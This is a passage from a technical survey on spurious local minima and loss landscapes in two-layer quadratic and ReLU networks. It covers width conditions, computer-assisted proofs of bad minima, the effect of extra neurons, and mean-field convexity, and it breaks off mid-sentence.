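The signs of the output weights matter. Suppose training also changes the output weights, all labels are positive, every wᵢ is 0 and every aᵢ is −1. The output weights stay negative at all nearby points, so no prediction is positive and the risk is no lower. This point is a local minimum at any width, and it is spurious because a single neuron with a positive output weight would lower the risk.

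### How wide must a quadratic network be?

When both layers are trained, claim (a) is therefore false, but claim (b), that there is a path along which the loss never increases, can still hold. In the example above, such a path first raises the output weights to positive values, which leaves the loss unchanged while the input weights are zero. Venturi and colleagues proved that the squared loss of a quadratic network has no spurious valleys if m ≥ 2d + 1, for both the empirical and the population risk. Their general theorem, based on the intrinsic dimension, would require d(d + 1)/2 neurons. They expect m ≥ d to be enough, and proved that for m ≤ d − 1 some data distribution produces arbitrarily bad valleys.

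Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, set every output weight to 1, so M has no negative eigenvalues and the network cannot output a negative number. They add weight decay, a penalty (λ/2) Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖² on the input weights, and their results hold for any data set and any smooth convex loss. Their first theorem requires m ≥ d.

Their better-known condition is m(m + 1)/2 > n, or roughly m ≥ √(2n). The abstract states it without qualification, and Venturi and colleagues cite it as a result about the ordinary loss. But the theorem concerns a modified loss, with weight decay and an added term ⟨C, Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ⟩, where C is a small random positive semidefinite matrix, and it assumes m < d. Under these conditions, with probability one over the draw of C, every local minimum of the modified loss is global and every saddle is strict. C can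 be arbitrarily small, so the lowest value of the modified loss can be arbitrarily close to the lowest value without C.

The random matrix C makes a counting argument possible. At a critical point every wᵢ satisfies (S + λI + C)wᵢ = 0, up to constant factors, where S now contains the derivatives of the loss. If the m weight vectors were linearly independent, this d × d matrix would map an m-dimensional space to zero, which imposes m(m + 1)/2 conditions on its entries. S depends on only n adjustable numbers, one per example. When m(m + 1)/2 exceeds n, a random C satisfies the conditions with probability zero, so the weight vectors are dependent and a version of step 3 applies. Without C, the proof does not rule out data sets for which the conditions hold.

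The MNIST training set gives a sense of the widths for a network with one output.

| Result | Weights in training | Loss | Width | Width for MNIST | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | Input only; fixed output weights of both signs | Squared | m ≥ 2d | 1,568 | Every local minimum is global |
| Du and Lee | Input only; output weights 1 | Convex, with weight decay | m ≥ d | 784 | Every local minimum is global |
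| Du and Lee | Input only; output weights 1 | Convex, with weight decay and random C | m(m + 1)/2 > n, m < d | 346 | Every local minimum is global, with probability one |
| Venturi and colleagues | Both layers | Squared | m ≥ 2d + 1 | 1,569 | No spurious valleys |

Gradient descent seems to succeed with far fewer neurons than the theorem of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues requires. They generated 100 examples with 20 Gaussian inputs and labels from a quadratic teacher, and counted a trial as a success only if gradient descent reached a global minimum from every random start. The success rate passed one half at a width of about 5.5, where the number of input weights roughly equals the number of examples, whereas their theorem requires 40 neurons. Spurious minima could still exist at the smaller widths, because the runs show only that training did not end in them.

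Weight decay also helps to connect the population and empirical risks. For Gaussian inputs, n ≥ d log d and a loss with bounded slope, Du and Lee show that, with high probability, the two risks differ by at most a constant times B²√(d/n) for all input weights of total norm at most B. The bound does not depend on the width.

### Two ReLU neurons

For the ReLU, the one positive result on an unmodified loss covers only a very small network. In *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*, a workshop paper of May 2018, Wu, Luo and Lee study a student and a teacher with two neurons each. The teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and have length one, the student's weight vectors are held to length one, and all output weights are 1. Under these conditions, every local minimum of the population risk with Gaussian inputs is global.

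When both student neurons point halfway between the two teacher neurons, the population risk is about 0.30 and, by symmetry, its gradient along the sphere is zero. This critical point is a saddle, because the risk rises if both neurons turn in the same direction but falls steadily to 0 if they turn in opposite directions until each matches a different teacher neuron.

The result does not extend to larger networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist for students and teachers of 6 to 20 neurons. They also assumed Gaussian inputs and orthonormal teacher weights, but did not constrain the lengths of the student's weight vectors.

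### A loss designed to have no bad minima

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017) replaced the squared loss in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*. They assume Gaussian inputs and a teacher with positive output weights and as many neurons as the student, at most the input dimension d. In their simulations, stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss failed to recover a ReLU teacher even with fresh examples at every step, which suggests that the population risk has spurious minima.

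They explain this with an exact formula. When all weight vectors have length one, the population risk is, up to a constant,

Σⱼ cⱼ² ‖Σᵢ aᵢ\*(wᵢ\*)^⊗j − Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ^⊗j‖².

Here the stars mark the teacher's weights, w^⊗j is the array of all products of j coordinates of w, and the numbers cⱼ depend only on the activation. Each term measures how closely the student matches one such array. The quadratic activation has only the terms j = 0 and j = 2, so a single matrix describes it. The ReLU has infinitely many terms, and they all share the same weights.

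Ge and colleagues first kept only the terms for j = 2 and j = 4. Gradient descent on the resulting loss recovered the teacher in simulations, but they could not prove that the loss has no spurious minima. They proved this for another loss, G, built from fourth-order terms. G penalises two student neurons for overlapping with the same teacher neuron, rewards each student neuron for aligning with some teacher neuron, and keeps the weight vectors close to length one.

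If the teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal and c₄ is nonzero, as it is for the ReLU, then every local minimum of G is global and every saddle is strict. The minima are exactly the teacher's weights, up to order, sign and a small rescaling. A linear regression then finds the output weights. The theorem is about a population objective, but Ge and colleagues show that a version computed from polynomially many examples has almost the same landscape.

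This approach requires no extra width, but the formula for G is correct only for Gaussian inputs and a teacher network of the assumed form. On other data, a minimum of G may not have low prediction error.

### Adding one neuron

In *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) assume almost nothing about the network and place no condition on its width. They add one exponential neuron, so that the original network's output f(x) becomes f(x) + α·exp(u·x + β), and add the penalty λα²/2 to the empirical loss. The result covers binary classification with labels ±1 and a smooth version of the hinge loss, and it requires that the original network can classify every training example correctly. Every local minimum of the new loss is then global and has α = 0, and the original network's weights at that point minimise the original loss.

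The first half of the proof shows that α = 0 at every critical point. Let P be the derivative of the classification loss with respect to α. Setting the derivatives of the full loss with respect to α and β to zero gives P + λα = 0 and αP = 0. Together these give λα² = 0, so α = 0.

When α = 0, changing the vector u has no effect, and at a local minimum a tiny α of either sign cannot lower the loss. Liang and colleagues derive from this that, for any polynomial in the inputs, multiplying its value at each training example by the example's label, loss derivative and a positive factor gives terms that sum to zero. Some polynomial has the same sign as the label on every training example, so each derivative must be zero, and every example's loss is at its minimum.

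Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2019), in *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, extended the result to the squared loss, other convex losses and networks with several outputs, adding one neuron per output. They also warned that a gradient method on the new loss may fail because β grows without bound.

Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, showed that the same device works without any neuron, or any network. For any loss L(θ) whose minimum is zero, let

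L̃(θ, α, β) = L(θ)·(1 + (αe^β − 1)²) + λα².

Every critical point of L̃ has α = 0 and L(θ) = 0. The bump loss from the first section has a spurious minimum at v = w = 1, where its value is 1. With λ = 1, the best choice of α for a given β makes the new loss there 1 + 1/(1 + e^{2β}), which is 1.5 at β = 0, 1.12 at β = 1 and 1.0025 at β = 3. Gradient flow keeps v and w fixed and increases β forever, while the loss approaches its original value of 1. The new loss has no bad local minimum there only because the minimum has moved to β = ∞. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi leave it to the reader to judge whether the result is "trivial, deep, or both".

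Liang and colleagues replied in December 2019, in their paper on decreasing paths to infinity. They penalise every weight, so the loss is coercive and a descent method cannot diverge to infinity. The task is again binary classification, with n distinct training inputs. The network has two layers, at least n + 1 neurons and the activation max(z, 0)². Neuron i has its own penalty, (λᵢ/3)(|aᵢ|³ + 2‖wᵢ‖³), where aᵢ is its output weight and wᵢ contains its input weights and bias. For almost every choice of sufficiently small λᵢ, the network classifies all training examples correctly at every local minimum of the penalised empirical loss.

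This proof also relies on counting dimensions. The n examples give only n loss derivatives, too few to balance the independently chosen penalties on n + 1 active neurons, so at least one neuron is zero at any local minimum. Changing that neuron's weights could lower the loss unless the remaining derivatives were tiny, and tiny derivatives mean correct classification. The conclusion is weaker than claim (a), because two local minima may both classify everything correctly and still have different losses.

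### Weight decay and convex programs

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020), Pilanci and Ergen showed that training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay on both layers has the same optimal value as a convex program, if the network is wide enough. The training objective is the empirical squared loss plus the penalty (λ/2) Σᵢ(aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²), and a width of n + 1 always suffices.

Three observations lead to the program. First, moving a positive factor between aᵢ and wᵢ leaves the network unchanged, and the smallest penalty over all such splits is λ|aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖. So a neuron can be described by a vector vᵢ = |aᵢ|wᵢ and a sign, with penalty λ‖vᵢ‖. Second, once we fix the set of examples on which a neuron is active, its outputs are linear in vᵢ, and the activity pattern is a set of linear inequalities on vᵢ. Third, two neurons with the same pattern and sign can be merged by adding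 their vectors, which does not increase the penalty. The program therefore has two vectors per pattern, one for each sign, and minimizes a squared loss plus a sum of norms under linear constraints. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) derives programs of the same kind for convolutional networks with two and three layers.

The number of patterns limits its use, since 100 examples in general position with ten inputs have almost four trillion patterns. The count is polynomial in the number of examples n for a fixed number of inputs d, and exponential in d.

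The program describes the global minimum, but gradient descent on the weights can still meet spurious local minima. One exists for the three examples from the previous section, x = −1, 0, 1 with labels 0, 1, 0, and a ReLU network whose biases are penalised like its other weights, with λ = 0.01. Every neuron there has input weight 0 and a positive bias equal to its output weight, chosen so that the network outputs c = 1/3 − λ/2 ≈ 0.328 everywhere. Near this point, every neuron is active on every example and has a positive output weight, so the network is an affine function Vx + B on the examples and the penalty is at least λB. The total loss is then at least B² − 2B/3 + 1/3 + λB. This bound is lowest at B = c, where it equals the loss at the point itself, so the point is a local minimum, with loss about 0.226. The network max(x + 1, 0) − 2max(x, 0) fits the data exactly and, with its weights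 balanced, has a loss of about 0.034.

This works for every width of two or more, as long as no neuron is zero. There is still a way out along a path where the loss never increases. The identical neurons can merge into one at constant loss, which leaves a zero neuron. That neuron can then grow with a negative output weight and lower the loss.

### Why the ReLU resists

Most of these proofs rely on a convex problem underlying the loss and a spare neuron that can always make a small move in whichever direction the convex problem requires. With the quadratic activation, two identical neurons w and w can become w + tb and w − tb. The sum of their matrices changes from 2wwᵀ to 2wwᵀ + 2t²bbᵀ, which has the same effect as adding a neuron in direction b, however far b is from w. The exponential neuron can likewise imitate any polynomial through small changes in its weights.

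Changing the input weights of two identical ReLU neurons from w to w + tb and w − tb leaves their combined output unchanged on every example where w·x is not close to zero, because max(w·x + tb·x, 0) + max(w·x − tb·x, 0) equals 2max(w·x, 0) there. To get a neuron that points along b, an existing neuron has to turn all the way to b, and the loss may rise on the way unless the neuron's output weight is zero.

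No theorem can show that every local minimum is global for plain ReLU training on arbitrary data, because of the spurious minima at the best affine fit described in the previous section. A positive result for the ordinary ReLU loss therefore has to restrict the data or specify where training starts. *On the Impact of Overparameterization* (2023) notes that many results specifying the starting point hold only when the number of neurons or examples goes to infinity.

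## Do bad local minima survive when the target is itself a small ReLU network?

Bad local minima survive even when the target is a small ReLU network and the data are simple. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and a teacher with k ReLU neurons and orthonormal weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ produces the labels without noise. The student is a ReLU network with m ≥ k neurons, so it can copy the teacher exactly. Every output weight is fixed at 1 unless stated otherwise, and training minimises the population risk. When m = k, spurious minima appear once the teacher has six neurons, and at 20 neurons gradient descent from a random start ends in one 94% of the time. Adding one or two student neurons removes most of these minima, but not all.

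Most papers on this problem work with half the population risk, F = L/2, and the losses in this section are values of F.

### The loss as a function of angles

For Gaussian inputs, the expectation in the risk has a closed form. If two weight vectors w and v meet at an angle θ, then

g(w, v) = E[σ(w·x)σ(v·x)] = (‖w‖‖v‖/2π)·(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ).

This is ‖w‖‖v‖/2 when the vectors point the same way, ‖w‖‖v‖/2π when they are at right angles, and 0 when they are opposite. Expanding the square in the risk gives

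F = ½ Σᵢⱼ g(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σᵢⱼ g(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ g(vᵢ, vⱼ).

The first sum penalises overlap between student neurons, the second rewards their overlap with teacher neurons, and the third is constant. The loss depends only on the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and the angles between them, so we can rotate the problem until the teacher's vectors are the coordinate axes.

### A proof by computer

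The formula gives an explicit gradient of F, but nobody has a closed-form solution for where that gradient is zero. Safran and Shamir therefore proved that a minimum exists near a point that gradient descent had found.

1. Run gradient descent from a random start until the gradient with respect to each neuron is at most 10⁻⁹, and keep the end point if F is clearly above 0.
2. Bound three quantities there. The gradient has length at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ > 0, and the third derivative in any direction is at most B throughout a ball around the point.
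3. By Taylor's theorem, a move of length t in any direction changes F by at least −εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6. When ε is tiny, this is positive at a radius r of about 2ε/λ, so F is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre.
4. A continuous function has a lowest point in a closed ball. Here that point cannot lie on the sphere, so it lies inside and is a local minimum.
5. A bound on how fast F can change shows that F stays above 0 in the whole ball, so the minimum is spurious.

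Rounding errors could invalidate step 2, so they computed the bounds in MATLAB's variable-precision arithmetic, which guarantees a chosen number of digits. The eigenvalue was the hardest to bound. They computed an approximate eigendecomposition in ordinary floating point, then used the guaranteed arithmetic to bound its distance from the true Hessian. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue differs from its approximation by more than that distance. The resulting theorem covers m = k for every k from 6 to 20, and m = k + 1 for k = 8 and for k from 10 to 19.

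The smallest case has six neurons on each side. With the teacher's vectors as axes, the student's weight vectors at the minimum are approximately

w₁ = (−0.60, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22)
w₂ = (0.31, 0.99, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05)
w₃ = (0.31, −0.05, 0.99, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05)

and so on up to w₆. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at least 0.0047, the true minimum lies within 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ of the computed point, and F there is about 0.025. The labels have a variance of about 2.04, so the student leaves roughly 2.5% of it unexplained.

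Five neurons are close to their teacher neurons, at an angle of about 18 degrees. The remaining one, w₁, points 140 degrees away from v₁. It can stay there because the ReLU is the sum of a linear half and an absolute-value half, max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2. A neuron that points along −v₁ matches the absolute-value half exactly and gets only the linear half wrong. The other five neurons supply the missing linear part by leaning towards v₁. Their components along v₁ add up to 1.54, and adding w₁'s −0.60 gives 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. If w₁ starts turning towards v₁, the others' lean becomes an error and the loss rises.

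Because the minimum is strict, the loss must rise along every path out of it, so claim (b) fails along with claim (a). This remains true when the output weights are also trained. A ReLU neuron with a positive output weight aᵢ affects the network only through the product aᵢwᵢ, and aᵢ cannot reach zero unless that product first leaves the ball around the minimum. Venturi and colleagues had to pick worst-case data distributions to get spurious valleys at every width, whereas here a spurious valley appears with an ordinary Gaussian.

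The theorem also holds with extra input dimensions, because padding the weight vectors with zeros gives a minimum of the larger problem. Random Gaussian teacher vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so using them changes F only slightly, and F is still higher on the small sphere than at its centre. Safran and Shamir conclude that in high dimension almost all teachers of these sizes lead to spurious minima.

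### From the population risk to a large sample

As the number of examples n grows, the average loss over the examples approaches its expectation uniformly over the ball. With enough examples, the empirical risk is therefore also higher on the same sphere than at the centre, so it has a local minimum inside. This minimum is spurious because the risk there is close to its population value, while the teacher's weights fit every example exactly. Safran and Shamir made this argument for small changes to the teacher, not for sampling, but it works for any disturbance that is small over the whole ball.

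The argument does not give a convenient sample size. At k = 6, the loss has an upward curvature of as little as 0.0047 in its flattest direction, so sampling noise must be very small for the conclusion to be certain.

### How often gradient descent ends in one

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each network size up to 20 neurons. They drew each initial weight vector from a Gaussian with an expected squared length of one, used a fixed step size of 0.1 and applied their verification procedure to the end points. Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 with 10,000 starts per size, using differential equations that describe gradient flow. The table gives the percentage of starts that ended in a spurious minimum.

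| Teacher neurons k | m = k, Safran and Shamir | m = k, Huang and colleagues | m = k + 1, Safran and Shamir | m = k + 1, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 58.5 | 54.6 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| 17 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 20.9 | 36.9 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 94.8 | – | – |

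The two sets of runs agree well when student and teacher have equal width. Both also show that one extra neuron helps a great deal for small teachers and much less for larger ones, but with that extra neuron the 2026 rates are often much higher, by more than chance would explain. With two or more extra neurons, and at most 20 in total, the 1,000 runs per size found no spurious minima.

The minima are bad mainly in that the student fails to recover the teacher. At k = 20 their average loss is 0.033, about 1% of the label variance.

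### Symmetry

The 36 weights at the k = 6 minimum take only five different values. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, the 2019 paper that began a series by Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field, studies such patterns. Reordering the student's neurons or the coordinates does not change F. At the global minimum, where each student neuron equals a teacher neuron, reordering both in the same way also leaves the weights unchanged. At the k = 6 minimum, this holds for every reordering that keeps the first neuron and the first coordinate in place. In experiments, spurious minima lose some of the global minimum's symmetry but keep much of it, though no theorem guarantees this for every spurious minimum.

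Because of the symmetry, minima with the pattern above can be found by solving five equations in five unknowns, whatever the value of k. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, solved such equations as power series in 1/√k, which allowed them to treat k as a real number. The critical point that becomes the k = 6 minimum also exists for smaller k, but it is a saddle until k ≈ 5.71. This is consistent with gradient descent finding no spurious minima with fewer than six neurons.

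They found two types of minima when m = k. In the first type, most student neurons match their teacher neurons and a few, p of them, point roughly the opposite way. For p = 1, 2 and 3 the loss is approximately

F ≈ p·(½ − 2/π²)/k ≈ 0.30p/k,

so it goes to zero as the network grows, even though p neurons remain wrong. The split of the ReLU into two halves explains the rate. To compensate for one reversed neuron, each of the others leans by only about 2/k, which adds an error of order 1/k to its absolute-value half. These errors are nearly independent, so their squares add up to a total of order 1/k. The formula keeps only the leading term, and at k = 6 it gives 0.050, twice the true value.

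In the second type, most or all student neurons point away from their teacher neurons, and the loss approaches ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18 as k grows. Random initialization at the usual scale seems to lead to the first type more often, but the reason is unclear.

The Hessian eigenvalues at the spurious minima and at the global minimum agree up to terms of order 1/√k, so the curvature of the loss cannot be used to tell which minimum training has reached. This is a problem for explanations of good generalisation that rely only on how flat a minimum is.

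### What an extra neuron does

Here too, splitting a neuron into copies turns one stationary point into a plateau of them in the wider network. With the output weights fixed at 1, a ReLU neuron wᵢ splits into αwᵢ and (1 − α)wᵢ, and the plateau is a line segment with one point for each α between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues trace neuron splitting to a 2000 paper by Fukumizu and Amari.

To see whether the loss can now fall, push the two copies apart, to αwᵢ + su and (1 − α)wᵢ − su for some direction u and a small s. Their combined output changes only near the boundary wᵢ·x = 0, where it rises slightly. If the student's output is too low near that boundary, the rise reduces the loss. To second order, the change in F is

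(s²/2)·(1/α + 1/(1 − α))·uᵀH′u.

H′ is the block of the Hessian for neuron i, minus ½I. The subtracted term accounts for the increase in loss from changing the neuron's total output, which moving the copies in opposite directions avoids. If H′ has a negative eigenvalue, every point on the line is a saddle.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that such a neuron exists at every spurious minimum with m ≤ k, provided that the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. At the k = 6 minimum the sum is 5.98. They could not prove this condition in general, and their bound for an arbitrary minimum is only km, so they tested it numerically. For each k from 6 to 100 they ran gradient descent 500 times from standard random starts and 100 times from starts with very large weights. Every minimum they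 found met the condition, and H′ had a negative eigenvalue for every neuron, so splitting any neuron would turn the minimum into a saddle.

H′ corresponds to the inner Hessian of Ding and colleagues. If that Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, every split with positive proportions is likewise a saddle. Their theorems do not cover the ReLU, which is not smooth.

For the ReLU, splitting a neuron affects the population risk and the empirical risk differently. On a finite sample with no example exactly on the boundary, the two copies still act as one neuron after any small enough change, so if the original point was a local minimum of the empirical risk, the split point is one too. The neighbourhood in which this holds shrinks as the sample grows, because more examples lie close to the boundary. An extra neuron therefore removes the bad local minimum from the population risk, but on a large finite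 sample it may only make the region around that minimum very small.

The extra neuron also changes the landscape around the global minima. Safran and colleagues showed that for m = k the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum, curving upwards in every direction. For m > k the global minima form connected sets, because a neuron that matches a teacher neuron can be split in any proportion without changing the loss. Near these sets the loss is not even convex. So extra width makes the global minima easier to reach, but the standard proof that gradient descent converges quickly near a global minimum no longer applies.

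### Minima that exist only in the wider network

Splitting accounts only for critical points inherited from the narrower network. Safran and Shamir found a minimum for k = 8 and m = 9 that does not come from splitting. Seven student neurons nearly match seven teacher neurons. The other two both point partly against the eighth teacher neuron, with coordinates −0.19 and −0.49 along v₈, but they point in different directions, so they are not copies of one neuron.

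Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, tracked families of spurious minima as the student network gets wider. When the student and teacher both have k neurons, minima in which one student neuron points away from its teacher neuron exist for k ≥ 6. With one extra student neuron they exist for k ≥ 8, and with two they are gone. The most symmetric minimum, in which every student neuron points away from its teacher neuron, becomes a saddle after one neuron is added, though the negative eigenvalue responsible is only about −0.0075 for large k. Less symmetric minima need more extra neurons to disappear.

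Huang and colleagues then measured how much these families matter in training. F depends on the weights only through the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ and wᵢ·vⱼ, and under gradient flow these overlaps obey a closed system of differential equations, so they tracked the overlaps instead of the weights. For m = k = 17 there are 442 overlaps, whatever the input dimension. The final losses from 10,000 random starting points clustered at a few separate levels.

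Each loss level corresponds to a number of anti-aligned neurons, which are student neurons that point opposite to a teacher neuron while the others compensate. If all anti-aligned neurons behave alike and all aligned neurons behave alike, 11 equations determine the stationary point for m = k. Their numerical solutions reproduce the observed loss levels. More anti-aligned neurons require more compensation, and beyond some number the configuration becomes unstable.

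The table shows where the 10,000 starts ended for a teacher with 17 neurons. The last row is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

| Anti-aligned neurons | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Other | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

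With one extra neuron, the family of minima with a single anti-aligned neuron vanishes, and the solver found no stable solution to its equations. Families with two or more anti-aligned neurons survive, and most failed runs now end with at least three. According to Huang and colleagues, these surviving minima arise only in the wider network, which is why the splitting argument does not cover them.

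This appears to contradict Arjevani and Field, who proved that minima with one wrongly matched teacher neuron survive the addition of a student neuron when k ≥ 8, but the two results may count wrong matches differently. In the minimum for k = 8 and m = 9, two student neurons point against the one wrongly matched teacher neuron. Counting student neurons would put that minimum in the family with two wrong matches.

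With two extra neurons, 0.36% of starts still ended in a spurious minimum. At that rate 1,000 runs would show about four cases, so finding none in the 2018 experiment did not prove that none exist. The exact rates are also uncertain. For k = 17 and m = 18, three tables in the 2026 paper give success rates of 57.5%, 59.3% and 64.2%. For m = 19, one table gives 99.6% and another 77.5%, with the output weights fixed in both cases. All the tables show a clear gain from extra neurons. Convergence theorems for infinitely wide students do not establish how many extra neurons are enough.

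Two further experiments support the compensation mechanism. In the first, anti-aligned neurons appeared with leaky ReLU, which has an absolute-value half, but not in a few runs with erf, an S-shaped activation that is symmetric about the origin and has no such half. In the second, Huang and colleagues forced the student's weight vectors to stay orthonormal, which prevents the aligned neurons from leaning. The separate loss levels disappeared, but training gave worse results. At m = k = 17 no run recovered the teacher, and the losses clustered around 0.22.

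The families also persist under more realistic conditions. When the teacher's vectors were random in 196, 392 or 784 dimensions, the loss levels blurred but stayed centred on the predicted values. Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once follows the same equations as its step size tends to zero.

### A convolutional network that escapes half the time or less

For these fully connected networks, there is no proof that gradient descent's success rate stays above a fixed level as k grows. *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives such a proof for a simpler network with a single filter. The network applies the same weight vector w to several non-overlapping patches z₁, z₂, … of the input and returns Σⱼ aⱼσ(w·zⱼ). A teacher of the same form, with filter w\* and output weights a\*, produces the labels. The inputs are Gaussian, the loss is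 the population risk, and training adjusts both w and a. Weight normalisation, which trains the direction of w separately from its length, lets one treat w as a unit vector.

The mechanism is visible in one derivative. If φ is the angle between w and w\*, the formula for g gives

dF/dφ = (1/2π)·(π − φ)·sin φ·(a·a\*).

If a·a\* is positive, w turns towards the teacher's filter. If it is negative, w turns away until it points in the opposite direction. If the teacher's output weights add up to zero, the best output weights for w = −w\* are a = −a\*/(π − 1), so a·a\* is negative. Near this point, any other angle or choice of a raises the loss, so it is a local minimum. It leaves 78% of the label variance unexplained, far more than the minima of the fully connected network.

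For this teacher, gradient flow shows which starts succeed. The product a·a\* changes at a rate proportional to

(sin φ + (π − φ)cos φ − 1)·‖a\*‖² − (π − 1)(a·a\*).

The first bracket is positive for angles below 90 degrees and negative above. If the angle starts below 90 degrees and a·a\* starts positive, both stay that way and the student recovers the teacher. If the angle starts above 90 degrees and a·a\* starts negative, the flow ends in the spurious minimum. When the random start is symmetric in both w and a, each of these cases has probability one quarter. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on whether the angle crosses 90 degrees or a·a\* changes sign first.

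Du, Lee and colleagues proved the corresponding result for gradient descent with weight normalisation. The algorithm recovers the teacher with at least a constant probability, so a few restarts make success almost certain, but it can also end in the spurious minimum with constant probability. Restarting also works for a fully connected student with m = k = 20, but only about one run in 17 succeeds, and the success rate fell with nearly every neuron added to the teacher.

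## What did the mean-field papers of 2018 show about very wide networks?

In April and May 2018 four groups studied training as the width m grows without limit and each neuron contributes a share 1/m of the output. They found that, in this limit, the distribution of the neurons follows a deterministic equation that does not depend on the width, and that the risk is convex in this distribution. Training can still get stuck at bad points, so reaching the global minimum requires further conditions, such as very simple data, added noise or a suitable starting distribution. The first of the four papers was by Mei and colleagues. The fourth, by Chizat and Bach, contains a global convergence theorem for training without noise, which the next section covers.

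### The risk as a function of a distribution

A mean-field network averages its neurons instead of summing them:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ h(x; θᵢ), with h(x; θᵢ) = aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Here θᵢ stands for the D trainable numbers of neuron i. Expanding the square in the population risk gives

L(θ) = E[y²] + (2/m) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where V(θ) = −E[y·h(x; θ)] measures how well a neuron matches the labels and U(θ, θ′) = E[h(x; θ)·h(x; θ′)] measures how much two neurons overlap. The order of the neurons does not matter, only what share of them sits at each point of the D-dimensional weight space. If ρ is the distribution of the neurons over that space, the risk is

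R(ρ) = E[y²] + 2∫V dρ + ∫∫U dρ dρ.

A network with m neurons corresponds to a ρ with mass 1/m at each of m points, and then R(ρ) equals L(θ) exactly.

To see that R is convex, take two distributions ρ₀ and ρ₁ whose networks compute f₀ and f₁. The mixture (1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁ computes (1 − t)f₀ + tf₁, so

R((1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁) = (1 − t)R(ρ₀) + tR(ρ₁) − t(1 − t)·E[(f₀ − f₁)²].

The last term can only lower the risk, so R never rises above the straight line between its values at ρ₀ and ρ₁. Mei and colleagues credit this observation to papers from 1996 and 2006.

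A wide finite network can achieve nearly the same risk as the best distribution of neurons. If one draws m neurons independently from an optimal ρ\*, the expected risk exceeds R(ρ\*) by 1/m times the variance of the neurons' outputs, averaged over x. The best network of width m is therefore within K/m of the lowest value of R, where K bounds the mean squared output of a neuron under ρ\*. With K = 1 and 1,000 neurons, the gap is at most 0.001.

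### Why convexity is not enough

Gradient descent cannot follow the mixture from ρ₀ to ρ₁, because neurons move continuously. As long as the neurons occupy two separate regions, the share in each region stays fixed.

The relevant quantity is

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫U(θ, θ′)ρ(dθ′) = −E[(y − f(x))·h(x; θ)].

If a small share t of the neurons jumped to θ, the risk would change by about 2t times the difference between Ψ(θ; ρ) and the average of Ψ over the current neurons. Under gradient descent, each neuron instead moves downhill on Ψ from where it is. This leads to two different conditions:

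- ρ is a global minimum when every neuron sits where Ψ(·; ρ) takes its smallest value over the whole weight space.
- ρ is a fixed point of training when every neuron sits where the gradient ∇Ψ(·; ρ) is zero.

The first condition follows from the identity

R(ρ′) − R(ρ) = 2∫Ψ(θ; ρ)(ρ′ − ρ)(dθ) + E[(f′ − f)²].

If ρ puts all its mass where Ψ is at its minimum, neither term on the right can be negative, so ρ is a global minimum. If Ψ is higher by Δ at some neurons, moving a small share t of them to the minimum changes the risk by at most −2Δt + Ct² for some constant C, which is negative for small t. Every global minimum is a fixed point, but there are usually more fixed points than global minima.

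The bump loss from the first section has h = vφ(w) and one example, x = y = 1. When every neuron sits at (v, w) = (1, 1), the network outputs 0 and Ψ = v(w − 1)²/8. The gradient of Ψ is zero there, so no neuron moves, at any width. But Ψ is 0 at (1, 1) and −1 at (−1, 1 + 2√2). Moving a share t of the neurons to the second point would lower the risk from 1 to (1 − t)².

Width helps on this loss if the neurons start in different places. Under gradient flow, each neuron moves as the single neuron did. If the starting distribution is symmetric, about 30% of the neurons begin in the bad region, drift to w = 1 and contribute nothing. Almost any other neuron eventually gives a positive output, and one such neuron is enough to bring the risk to 0. The probability that ten neurons with independent starts all get stuck is therefore about 7 in a million. But if every neuron starts in the bad region,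 training ends at risk 1 even with infinitely many neurons.

### The limiting equation

At each step, stochastic gradient descent draws a new example (x, y) and changes every neuron by

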